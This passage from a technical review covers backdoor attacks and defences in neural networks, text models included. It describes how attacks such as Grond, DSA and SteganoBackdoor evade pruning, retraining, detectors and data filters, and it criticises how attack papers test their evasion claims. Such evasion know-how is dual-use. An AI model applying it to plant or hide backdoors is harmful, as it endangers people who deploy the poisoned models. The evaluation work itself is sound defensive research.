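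Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization or PAM, tries to push the model further along the line. At each training step, it moves a short distance ρ from the current weights θ back towards the backdoored ones:

$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta\rVert}$$

The backdoor is stronger at θ′, so training there gives a stronger correction, which PAM applies to θ. PAM needs images containing something like the trigger, which it gets from BTI-DBF's trigger inversion. At least in this case, then, a lasting repair depends on partly finding the backdoor.

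On CIFAR-10, PAM left an average attack success rate of 2.2%, which rose to only 4.6% after the same retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, the rate rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, and PAM lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Min and colleagues used a ρ of 0.5 for Blended and 0.9 for BadNets, but a defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. They suggest choosing ρ so that benign accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

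### Backdoors built to outlast fine-tuning

A supply-chain attacker can also prepare a model in advance to withstand repair. Liu and colleagues foresaw in 2018 that, because fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, the attacker could look for a starting point close to a good solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but pointed out that with enough noise, fine-tuning would amount to training from scratch. That would remove any backdoor, but also the benefit of downloading a trained model. None of the repairs described here has been proven to work, though theorists have found repairs with guarantees for some restricted problems.

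In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removes ordinary backdoors because networks tend to forget behaviour that the new training data doesn't exercise. The attack weakens this tendency by leaving the model in a wide, flat region of weights, where the backdoor keeps working even as fine-tuning changes the weights.

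Pham and colleagues tested the new attack against plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM and NAD, on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ten classes of larger photographs. They also measured attack success along the straight line between the weights of a backdoored model and those of its fine-tuned version. Attack success fell to nearly zero by the fine-tuned end for an ordinary BadNets backdoor, but stayed high along the whole line for the new attack.

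This attack requires full control of training, so it doesn't threaten a defender who trains a model on poisoned data. It is also designed specifically to survive fine-tuning. A backdoor that tolerates small changes to the weights may not survive pruning, which removes whole neurons.

### Repairs aimed at the trigger's effect

If forgetting is unreliable, a defender can train directly against what the trigger does inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues estimate its effect on the representation just before the class scores, without looking for the trigger itself. For each class k, they calculate the smallest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

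$$\min_s\;\tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(r_i+s)\ge 0$$

for every image i and every other class j, where r is an image's representation and w holds the last layer's weights for a class. This is a standard type of problem with a single best solution, so it avoids the uncertain search over pixels in Neural Cleanse. The logic is otherwise similar, since the target class should need an unusually small shift. On CIFAR-10, the shift for the target class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below average in six backdoored models. In a clean model, the smallest was 1.48 below.

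The method then fine-tunes the model to label clean images correctly both with and without the target class's shift. In the same tests as the six older repairs, it reduced the average attack success rate to 2.43% on CIFAR-10 and 2.39% on traffic signs. FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10, in both accuracy and attack success, but far worse on traffic signs.

Iwahana and colleagues also tried the repair without identifying the target class, using the shift for a random class at each step. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was still only 4.73%, but benign accuracy fell to 90.62%, compared with 92.24% for the full method. The accuracy gap was larger on Tiny ImageNet, at 53.81% compared with 58.88%. In these tests, the repair removed most of the backdoor's effect without identifying the target class, and identifying it mainly helped preserve accuracy.

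The full method assumes that there is only one target class. None of the six attacks was the kind that Pham and colleagues built to survive fine-tuning, so the tests do not show whether a more precise repair would remove such an attack.

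## What do attack papers test when they claim to evade every defence?

In their paper on the Grond attack, Xu and colleagues criticise other attack papers, arguing that researchers usually design a backdoor to evade one kind of defence and rarely test it against the rest. According to their abstract, they examined 12 earlier attacks and 17 defences. The defences are nine repair methods, five detectors that inspect a finished model, two methods that screen inputs, and confusion training (CT), which uses deliberately mislabelled clean images to find poisoned ones.

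The paper does not test every attack against every defence. It tests all 12 attacks against the nine repairs, but only three against the input screens and only one against CT. It reports the five detectors' results only for Grond.

### Twelve attacks and nine repairs

The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after three of the nine repairs, at a poisoning rate of 5%. Xu and colleagues count an attack as surviving a repair if its success rate stays above 60%, and the last column shows the results of that test for all nine repairs. Narcissus is a clean-label attack from 2023.

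| Attack | No defence | ANP | CLP | FT-SAM | Repairs survived, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 2.84% | 2 |
| Blended | 100% | 0.33% | 0.54% | 1.73% | 4 |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 0.49% | 2.12% | 1.03% | 0 |
| SSDT | 90.30% | 0.60% | 1.20% | 0.60% | 0 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.67% | 67.73% | 99.62% | 22.40% | 4 |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 23.98% | 5 |
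| Grond | 98.04% | 94.01% | 87.89% | 80.07% | 9 |

Each of the 12 earlier attacks failed against at least one repair. WaNet's success rate fell from 99.37% to under 5% after each of the four pruning methods and each of the five retraining methods. FT-SAM brought the success rates of all 12 attacks below 24%, so that repair alone would have defeated them all by the 60% rule.

Xu and colleagues trace these failures to a few neurons that respond unusually strongly to the trigger. For ten of the attacks, pruning the neurons with the highest trigger-activated change (TAC) removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

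The 60% rule makes the earlier attacks look weaker than they might be in practice. Narcissus's success rate never fell below 23.98% after any of the nine repairs, so it would have survived all of them under a 20% threshold. Random guessing would pick the target class 10% of the time, and succeeding about one time in four may be enough for an attacker who can try again.

The finding also depends on the data set. On 200 classes of larger photographs from ImageNet, Xu and colleagues ran eight of the earlier attacks against three repairs. One attack, AdvDoor, still worked after all three, with success rates between 61.31% and 100%. FT-SAM's default settings cut benign accuracy to 46.5%, so Xu and colleagues had to shorten the retraining, which may have made FT-SAM weaker in this test.

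### Grond against the same repairs

Grond spreads the backdoor over many neurons, which weakens the signal that these repairs rely on. Its poisoned images keep their correct labels, so they all come from the target class. At a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, half of the 5,000 training images in the target class, birds, carry the trigger.

Xu and colleagues tested the nine repairs against Grond at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, and the attack still worked in all 27 tests. Its lowest success rate was 76.92%, after FT-SAM at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

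Grond's trigger alone can't explain these figures. AdvDoor uses the same trigger and target class, yet FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 1.23%. This comparison matters because the trigger is a faint pattern that ordinary models already tend to mistake for the target class. A model without a backdoor might therefore misclassify many triggered images too, and no repair would change that. Grond's paper doesn't settle this directly, because it leaves the attack success rate blank in its results for a clean model.

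Xu and colleagues also designed two adaptive defences against their own attack. The first prunes the neurons with the highest TAC. This is a hard test for the attack because no real defender could calculate TAC. For Grond, pruning these neurons also reduced benign accuracy, so the backdoor was difficult to separate from the model's ordinary abilities.

The second defence, which is much gentler, adds noise to some of the model's weights and checks whether the backdoor stops working. With the strongest noise, benign accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, while the attack success rate rose slightly, to 99.74%. The paper describes limits on the size of the noise but no search for noise that would expose the backdoor, though the same group's detector, BAN, performs such a search. Researchers who want their attack to succeed may not be the best people to design the strongest defence against it.

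The paper also tests adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it. It concludes that this does not reduce the attack success rate, but in its results the rate fell from 98.04% to 89.69% on the main network, ResNet-18, and from 81.07% to 64.30% on DenseNet121.

Grond did worse when Xu and colleagues changed the network. They tested it on four other network designs against FT-SAM, I-BAU and FST, using one trigger generated from a model of the same design and another from a ResNet-18. Grond's success rate fell below 60% in seven of these 24 tests. On InceptionNeXt, the ResNet-18 trigger had success rates of 2.17% after FT-SAM and 3.82% after FST, while the matching trigger stayed above 90% after both. An attacker who trains the model could use the matching trigger.

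That wouldn't help on DenseNet121, where even the matching trigger worked on only 16.91% of images after FT-SAM and 54.76% after I-BAU. The paper accurately says that Grond gets past most defences on these networks. But by the standard it applies to the 12 earlier attacks, at least one repair also beats Grond on DenseNet121.

### What the detectors flagged

For the detectors, Xu and colleagues trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models at each poisoning rate. The table gives the number that each detector flagged.

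| Detector | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| TABOR | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unicorn | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

These detection rates are low but not zero. The table has no column for clean models, so it doesn't show how many of the models would have been flagged even without a backdoor. In the same group's earlier tests, Neural Cleanse flagged none of 60 clean models, so its five detections in the first column are probably real.

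The zeros for Unicorn are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues say that Unicorn tends to report every class as a target, even in clean models. They may have counted no detections because reporting every class does not single out the real target.

They also tested two ways of screening inputs. SCALE-UP amplifies an image's pixels and checks whether the model's answer changes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it flagged 18.39% of triggered images and 17.96% of clean ones, so it was no better than chance. IBD-PSC runs the same check but amplifies the model's weights instead. It flagged 5.82% of clean images and no triggered ones.

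However, the trigger did affect IBD-PSC's scores. With an uninformative score, a triggered image has a 50% chance of looking more suspicious than a clean one. In this test the chance was 6%, so triggered images nearly always looked less suspicious. A defender who also flagged unusually low scores might have caught many of them. This would not have worked at a poisoning rate of 5%, where the chance was 57%.

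### Confusion training and the poisoning rate

CT is the only one of the 17 defences that inspects the training data. Two figures describe how well it did: its precision and its recall, the share of the poisoned images that it found. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it found 2,499 of 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 clean ones:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{2499}{2500} = 99.96\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{2499}{2499+671} = 78.8\%$$

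At 1%, it found 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 6,690:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{208}{500} = 41.6\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{208}{208+6690} = 3.0\%$$

The full results for Grond on CIFAR-10 are as follows:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,499 of 2,500 | 671 | 99.96% | 78.8% |
| 2.5% | 115 of 1,250 | 7,220 | 9.2% | 1.6% |
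| 1% | 208 of 500 | 6,690 | 41.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 90 of 250 | 6,738 | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.3% | 29 of 150 | 6,349 | 19.3% | 0.5% |

At 2.5%, CT flagged 14.8% of the clean images but only 9.2% of the poisoned ones, so a defender would have done better by picking images at random. CT did work against BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1%, where it found all 500 poisoned images with 73 false alarms.

Xu and colleagues think this is because Grond's trigger uses the features the model uses to recognise real birds, and CT is designed to destroy those features. This doesn't explain why CT succeeded at 5%. Perhaps the model learns the trigger as a separate rule once half of the birds carry it, but the paper doesn't test this.

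Removing the flagged images at 1% would leave 292 poisoned images in the data. That is probably enough for the attack to work, since Grond had a success rate of 90.10% with 150.

The paper's list of contributions includes the claim that Grond resists a "proactive defense", meaning CT, but doesn't mention the poisoning rate. The paper later states that CT fails only when that rate is below 5%. In any case, someone who downloads a Grond model doesn't have the training data, so they couldn't run CT.

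### Three tests for eighteen defences

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who tampers with the code that calculates the loss during training but never sees the data or the finished model. According to the abstract, such an attack "can evade any known defense".

They list 18 defences in three groups and test one from each group:

- Neural Cleanse represents seven methods that change the input and observe the model's answers. STRIP is in this group too.
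- SentiNet represents nine methods that look for unusual behaviour inside the model. It finds the part of an image that most influenced the answer, then pastes that part onto other images to see whether they get the same answer.
- Gradient shaping represents two methods that limit how much any single example can change the model during training.

The tests used a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier and a nine-pixel trigger. The backdoor worked at least 99.15% of the time in all three tests, and evading the defence reduced accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points.

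These results come from three differently trained models. To evade Neural Cleanse, the malicious code made small masks less effective, so the search found a larger mask than it would for a clean model. To evade SentiNet, the code made the model's focus on triggered images resemble its focus on ordinary ones. The attack needed no special changes to evade gradient shaping, which assumes that poisoned examples are rare, because it affects every batch of training data. No model had to pass more than one of the tests, so the results do not show that one backdoor can evade all three defences at once.

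The second group also combines methods with little in common. Besides SentiNet, it contains Spectral Signatures and activation clustering, which filter training data, and Fine-Pruning, which removes inactive neurons. Hiding the model's focus on the trigger would not obviously protect a backdoor from pruning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a similar change to the loss would evade these other methods, but they did not test it against them. They had a good reason to leave out the data filters, because the attack creates its poisoned images during training and leaves none in the data set.

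The phrase "any known defense" also leaves out defences that examine code. The paper says that inspecting the code can reveal the attack, and that manual review is the only protection open-source machine-learning software has against malicious additions.

It then proposes its own defence. An expert checks and signs a record of every step in the normal loss calculation, and the training program compares each round of training with that record. The attack needs extra steps, which would show up as a mismatch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to avoid this check without harming the model's accuracy.

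### When a successful defence counts as an evasion

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, describe a data-poisoning attack that exploits a weakness in repairing models by retraining them on clean images. Retraining mostly corrects a model's behaviour on inputs that resemble those images. DSA's triggered images lie where clean images are scarce, so retraining has less effect on the backdoor. They write that "fine-tuning, pruning, detection, and model inspection all fail to neutralize DSA".

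One set of tests covers defences labelled "pre-training", which here include detecting a backdoored model before anyone uses it. Of the four methods tested, at least three do not clean the training data. Neural Cleanse inspects a finished model, STRIP screens inputs, and a third method uses heat maps to show which parts of an image influenced a finished model's answer.

According to the paper, the fourth defence, SampDetox, does remove poisoned samples before training. It reduced DSA's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.97%. The highest rate for any other attack was 7.61%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that DSA is harder for this kind of defence to identify. That may be true, but SampDetox still stopped about five in six triggered images.

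The DSA experiments included none of the filters based on latent separability, such as Spectral Signatures or SPECTRE. This omission matters more than it would for Grond, because DSA's victim has the poisoned data and could run any of these filters.

DSA's results against retraining are stronger. The table gives its success rates after FST:

| Poisoning rate | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
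|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 87.8% | 52.3% | 55.8% |
| 1% | 96.7% | 79.4% | 40.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 60.2% | 71.3% | 31.5% |

None of the six rival attacks kept more than 13.8% in any of these settings, so DSA is a real advance on them. But it fails in five of the 12 settings by the 60% rule. According to the paper's text, DSA leads the best rival by 50 to 85 percentage points across all data sets and poisoning rates, but in the paper's table the lead ranges from 30 points to nearly 100.

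Wang and colleagues also tried two simpler kinds of retraining. On traffic signs at a poisoning rate of 5%, an older attack, SSBA, did better than DSA against both. Its success rates were 90.1% and 88.4%, compared with 74.8% and 69.1% for DSA.

The paper claims complete immunity to neuron-pruning defences, but it bases this on two methods, both tested only on CIFAR-10. Fine-Pruning disabled the backdoor only after removing nearly all 512 filters in a layer, by which point the model's ordinary accuracy had collapsed. RNP found almost nothing to prune. The paper doesn't report results for ANP or CLP.

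DSA's durability also depends on the attacker's resources. The attacker needs their own clean classifier to design the trigger. When Wang and colleagues used a very small network as this classifier, the backdoor still worked on more than 99% of triggered images before any repair. After repair with FST, its success rate was 43.92%, compared with 87.12% when the trigger was designed with the largest classifier in that test.

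### A joint score for five filters

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) avoids one of these problems by testing its attack against several defences in a row. The backdoor makes a text classifier give the attacker's answer whenever a text contains a phrase such as "James Bond". None of the poisoned training texts contains the phrase, so a filter that looks for a trigger in the training data has little to detect.

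The joint score works as follows:

1. Run five filters over the training data, one after another.
2. Remove a poisoned text if any of the filters flags it.
3. Train a new model on what remains.
4. Measure the attack success rate of that model.

In one test, Xue and colleagues added 50 poisoned texts to 67,349 examples from film reviews and trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether each was positive. Without the filters, the backdoor worked 93.5% of the time. The filters removed 13 of the 50 poisoned texts, and the success rate fell only to 88.1%. For BadNL, an older attack whose poisoned texts do contain the phrase, the rate fell from 97.3% to 14.6%.

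The SteganoBackdoor paper also compared six attacks, giving each enough poisoned texts to reach a success rate of 99%. SteganoBackdoor's joint score was between 79.5% and 92.3% across three data sets and two models, while none of the other five attacks scored above 60.2%. With only 50 poisoned texts, SteganoBackdoor's score could be much lower, such as 56.7% for the trigger "John Wick" in a larger language model.

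The test favours the defender because the filters use a model that matches the victim's, and clean texts stay in the data even when a filter flags them. Four of the five filters each set their threshold to flag 5% of clean texts, or about 3,400 of the film-review examples. A defender who removed every text those four flagged would lose between 5% and 20% of the clean data, depending on how much the flags overlapped.

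The experiments use all five filters on training data, although the main text presents them as a mixture of pre-training, post-training and inference-time methods. STRIP, for example, normally screens live inputs. The poisoned training texts don't contain the trigger, so STRIP has nothing to detect in them. It might work once the model is in use, because the attacker's text then has to contain "James Bond". Xue and colleagues did not test that, or any repair of the finished model. None of the five filters looks for separate groups in the model's representations, as activation clustering does.

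The paper also acknowledges that the attacker must know how the victim's model divides text into tokens, the short pieces it processes. Poisoned texts designed for RoBERTa worked 93.5% of the time on RoBERTa but only 5.5% on BERT, a similar model that divides text differently.

### Where the claims go further than the tests

The table sorts the main tests in the four papers by stage, with detection and repair of a finished model in separate rows.

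| Stage | Grond | Blind Backdoors | DSA | SteganoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | CT | None | SampDetox | Five filters |
| In-training | None | Gradient shaping | None | None |
| Post-training: detection | Five detectors | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse, heat maps | None |
| Post-training: repair | Nine repairs, adversarial training | None | Three kinds of retraining, two of pruning | None |
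| Inference-time | SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC | SentiNet | STRIP | None |

**Stages excluded by the threat model.** Some of the gaps are reasonable. Grond's victim never controls the training run, so in-training defences don't apply. In *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies a pretrained image encoder, a network that turns pictures into representations for other people's models to use. *DSBA* notes that the attack affects only customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source. For attacks like these, "every defence" can only mean every defence available to the victim. But in the last two columns the victim has the data, runs the training and controls the finished model, so every "None" there marks a defence that the victim could have used.

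Using one defence to represent a whole stage can be misleading, as the results for AdvDoor show. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked on 99.99% of triggered images after FST but on only 1.23% after FT-SAM. A paper that tested AdvDoor only against FST could have called it immune to retraining. Wang and colleagues, who introduced DSA, name I-BAU and FT-SAM among the defences that defeat earlier attacks, but the strongest retraining method they ran was FST.

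**Defences tested one at a time.** A defender can run several detectors on the same model. With Grond at a poisoning rate of 5%, the five detectors raised 13 flags in total across 20 models. A defender who used all five would catch five of the 20 models (25%) if the flags overlapped as much as possible, and 13 (65%) if they never overlapped. The published figures don't show where in this range the combined detection rate falls. Running more detectors would also produce more false alarms.

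Xu and colleagues ran FeatureRE and Unicorn on Grond with the default settings from the detectors' published code. In the same group's earlier work on BAN, FeatureRE missed even BadNets until they adjusted its settings, so the settings, rather than the attack, may explain why it flagged none of the 60 Grond models. They didn't test BAN on Grond in this paper, although it was the best detector in their earlier comparison. They also shortened one stage of CT to save time, though CT still found every BadNets image.

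**A paper can choose a favourable poisoning rate for each test.** Averaged over the five retraining methods, Grond's success rate was 93.44% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 84.82% at 0.5%. The higher rate makes the backdoor more durable, but at that rate CT also finds nearly all the poisoned images. A claim to evade several defences should therefore hold at a single rate. Grond comes closest to meeting this standard at 1%. At that rate, on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on at least 79.17% of triggered images after every repair, no detector flagged more than five of the 20 models, and CT missed more than half of the poisoned images.

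## Were the defences a fair test?

At a poisoning rate of 1%, confusion training missed more than half of Grond's poisoned images but found all of those from BadNets. The comparison makes the misses evidence of Grond's stealth. If confusion training had missed the BadNets images too, the cause would probably have been the defence or its settings.

A fair test therefore needs three more runs in the same setting. One is the new attack with no defence, to check that the backdoor works at all. Another is a known attack, which the defence should catch, and the last is a clean model, which it should leave alone. For a detector, the results combine like this:

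| Known attack | New attack | Clean model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | The new attack evades this detector |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | The detector doesn't work in this setting |
| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | The detector flags everything |
| Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | Unclear, since the first flag may be a false alarm |

Each cell is a rate measured over many models. A detector that flags 5% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones can't tell them apart, but one that flags 25% of backdoored models and no clean ones sometimes can.

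### Known attacks that defences miss

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. The classifiers came from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by an American intelligence research agency. One of the detectors, PICCOLO, which searches for trigger words, correctly identified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones.

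They then planted ordinary backdoors in models trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and PICCOLO detected almost none of them. A researcher who tested a new attack against PICCOLO on SST-2 could therefore report near-total evasion for a backdoor that isn't stealthy.

Training settings also affect how easily a backdoor is detected. Yan and colleagues made models learn the poisoned examples either more or less intensively than usual, and tested both changes on 18 combinations of data set, trigger and detector. Each change made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18. A fair comparison between a new attack and a known one therefore has to use the same kind of training for both.

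The check also has to use the same poisoning rate as the test itself. Wu and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) against the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. With a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 of the images ABL isolated were poisoned, but with a rate of 5%, none were. A successful check at 10% would not show whether ABL was working at 5%.

More poison can also make a backdoor easier to repair. For several repairs that use fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues found that as the poisoning rate increased, the attack success rate (ASR) first rose and then fell sharply. They think this is because heavy poisoning leaves the model worse at its ordinary task, so fine-tuning changes the weights more. In one case, the backdoored model correctly classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%.

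The known attack should also be about as strong as the new one. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) took four detectors with perfect scores on one set of language models and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The worst detector did about as well as random guessing. On question-answering models, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

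### What published defence tests leave out

Attack researchers mostly use other people's defences, so gaps in how those defences were tested carry over to their own work. Abad and colleagues looked for such gaps in 183 defence papers from nine leading conferences. Nearly 60% of the defences are applied after training and 33% during it. Fewer than 5% are applied before training or combine stages, and fewer than 1% cover every stage of training.

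About 58% of the surveyed papers consider an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence. The share is 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. The survey's introduction says such tests are almost never done, but its own count contradicts this.

Only nine of the 183 papers report how stealthy their test attacks were and in what sense. Beating five attacks of the same kind may be no stronger evidence for a defence than beating one.

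The defences were also tested on a narrow range of datasets and attacks. More than 73% were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. BadNets and Blended are the most common test attacks, and the five most common all date from 2021 or earlier. Most papers don't discuss how their defence affects a clean model.

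### Re-running the defences

Abad and colleagues then ran 16 defences themselves (parts of the paper say 15) against five attacks. They used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They tested three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that few defence papers include. Poisoning rates ran from 0.5% to 20%, with 0% as the clean control. The main experiments took more than 170 days of computing time.

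Some of the attacks barely worked even without a defence. The table gives the range of average attack success rates across the four networks:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9–100% | 97.4–99.3% | 79.7–83.3% |
| Blended | 100% | 37.0–99.5% | 84.7–90.8% |
| WaNet | 54.4–99.9% | 34.2–47.9% | 47.9–68.1% |
| AdvDoor | 2.7–5.9% | 95.8–100% | 0–0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.1–0.2% | 47.2–84.0% | 0.2–1.7% |

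A detector that misses Narcissus on MNIST hasn't failed, because the attack hardly produces a working backdoor there. Similarly, if WaNet still has a 40% success rate on CIFAR-100 after a repair, the repair may have barely lowered that rate.

The next table gives averages for eight of the defences on CIFAR-100. The four networks average about 80% accuracy when trained on clean data without a defence. Runs that failed or timed out are missing, so small differences between rows mean little.

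| Defence | Accuracy, no poison | Accuracy, 5% poison | ASR, 0.5% poison | ASR, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 34.3% | 22.0% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| CBD | 44.1% | 46.4% | 30.4% | 13.2% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 55.0% | 41.4% | 79.6% |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 80.0% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 61.2% | 48.6% | 78.0% |
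| META-SIFT | 12.6% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 47.5% |

PDB and NAD offer the best compromise between keeping accuracy and removing backdoors, but neither comes close to the results in most defence papers. I-BAU roughly halves the accuracy of a clean model. Incompatibility clustering keeps most of the accuracy but leaves the backdoors working. Against BadNets, the oldest attack in the test, it left an average success rate of 93.8%. Jin and colleagues got attack success below 1% in most of their own tests of the method, so evading it in this new setting proves very little about an attack.

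However, the test was hard on some defences, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If a dirty-label attack has a single target class, a poisoning rate of 1% adds 500 poisoned images to that class, so half of its images are poisoned. At 5%, five in six are poisoned. The guarantee for Spectral Signatures assumes that less than half of a class is poisoned, which held only at the 0.5% rate. In Jin and colleagues' tests of incompatibility clustering, the attacker poisoned at most 20% of one class.

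On ImageNet-1K, META-SIFT was the only defence that worked. It kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success at or below 0.7% for each of the three attacks that worked there. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced a clean model's accuracy to 12.6%. META-SIFT only selects clean images, so its score depends heavily on how the model is then trained, and success on one data set is weak evidence that it is the best defence.

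Several other defences made the ImageNet models useless. After NAD, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The reported attack success rate was 50% at most poisoning rates, probably because each model gave the same answer to every input, and in about half of the models that answer happened to be the target class. The 50% is therefore not good evidence that NAD partly repaired the models.

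Abad and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN on ten poisoned models per setting. The detectors found BadNets and AdvDoor across different networks when those attacks worked, but missed Narcissus even when it worked. Missing Narcissus is better evidence of its stealth than a failed detection alone, because the detectors caught other attacks. However, the description doesn't mention clean models, so it gives no false-alarm rate for comparison.

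### Luck and settings

A single run can give a misleading picture of how well a defence works. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using the BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Benign accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. If a defence fails in three runs out of ten, a researcher who runs it once has a 30% chance of reporting that the attack evades it.

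Some of this variation may come from which images the attacker poisons. Wu and colleagues note that attack success often fluctuates when researchers choose those images at random, and found that the choice matters more at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 10%.

Abad and colleagues tested whether defences carry over to other data by measuring how far attack success on each data set lies from the average across data sets. If a defence leaves success rates of 10%, 30% and 80%, the average is 40%, the distances are 30, 10 and 40 points, and the score is their average, about 27. Lower scores mean more consistent results, but a defence can also be consistent because it damages the model on every data set. I-BAU, PDB and Trap and Replace scored best, but I-BAU and Trap and Replace ruined accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB didn't work there at all.

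All these experiments used the default settings from each defence's published code. Abad and colleagues consider this the only fair choice, but concede that it "may (and probably did)" make several defences look worse than they are. Some defences were probably affected more than others. When Wu and colleagues varied one important setting for each of several defences, attack success changed little for ABL and I-BAU but a great deal for pruning methods such as ANP and CLP.

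Default settings are reasonable for comparing defences, because they reflect what a user without expert knowledge would get. Results at those settings are weaker evidence that an attack evades a defence, because a determined defender would at least tune the defence until it caught BadNets.

### Clean models that look backdoored

A scanner that raises a false alarm may have found a trigger that works although nobody planted it. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for these "natural backdoors" and found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65.

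A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet model assign 93.82% of the test images to a single class. Inserting the word "tomatoes" into positive film reviews made a text model classify 90% of them as negative. Finding such a trigger reveals a real weakness in the model but does not show that an attacker planted it.

Reese and colleagues looked for the same problem in TrojAI's traffic-sign models and found a clearer difference between natural weaknesses and planted triggers. Excluding patches that reproduced a planted trigger, they found no small patch on a sign that worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. They concluded that natural weaknesses had probably not distorted the detectors' scores in that round.

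They also found that, in some rounds, the clean models most often misjudged tended to have received stronger adversarial training. The clean models in an attack paper should therefore be trained exactly like the backdoored ones, except without the poison.

### One thousand downloaded models

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose a company downloads 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, and scans them with a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models and, on average, 49.5 of the 990 clean ones. The share of flags that are right is

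$$\frac{0.9\times 10}{0.9\times 10 + 0.05\times 990} = \frac{9}{58.5} \approx 15\%$$

So about 85% of the flags are false alarms. The scan is still useful, because it narrows 1,000 models to about 59, and only one of the remaining 941 has a backdoor. But the company can't treat a flag as proof. For half the flags to be right, the scan would have to flag only about 0.9% of clean models.

In a typical research test, half the models have backdoors. With 500 backdoored models and 500 clean ones, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The difference comes only from the proportion of backdoored models.

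The same calculation can use the TrojAI figures that Yan and colleagues report. The second detector, DBS, also searches for triggers, while the third classifies a model using statistics of its weights.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 8.1 | 39.6 | 17% |
| DBS | 6.9 | 168.3 | 4% |
| Weight-statistics classifier | 6.9 | 0 | 100% |

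The last row is too good to rely on, because that test had only 70 clean models. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of clean models on average would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 70. It would flag about 40 of the company's clean models.

The company can use a second detector to check the first one's flags. If the second has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag about 8 backdoored models and 2.5 clean ones, so 77% of the remaining flags will be right. It is doubtful that the mistakes are independent, though, because two methods that search for triggers may find the same natural backdoor in a clean model.

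A paper should always report a detection rate together with the false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a researcher could make almost any attack look stealthy by setting the detector's threshold so strictly that it flags very little.

### What an attack paper should report

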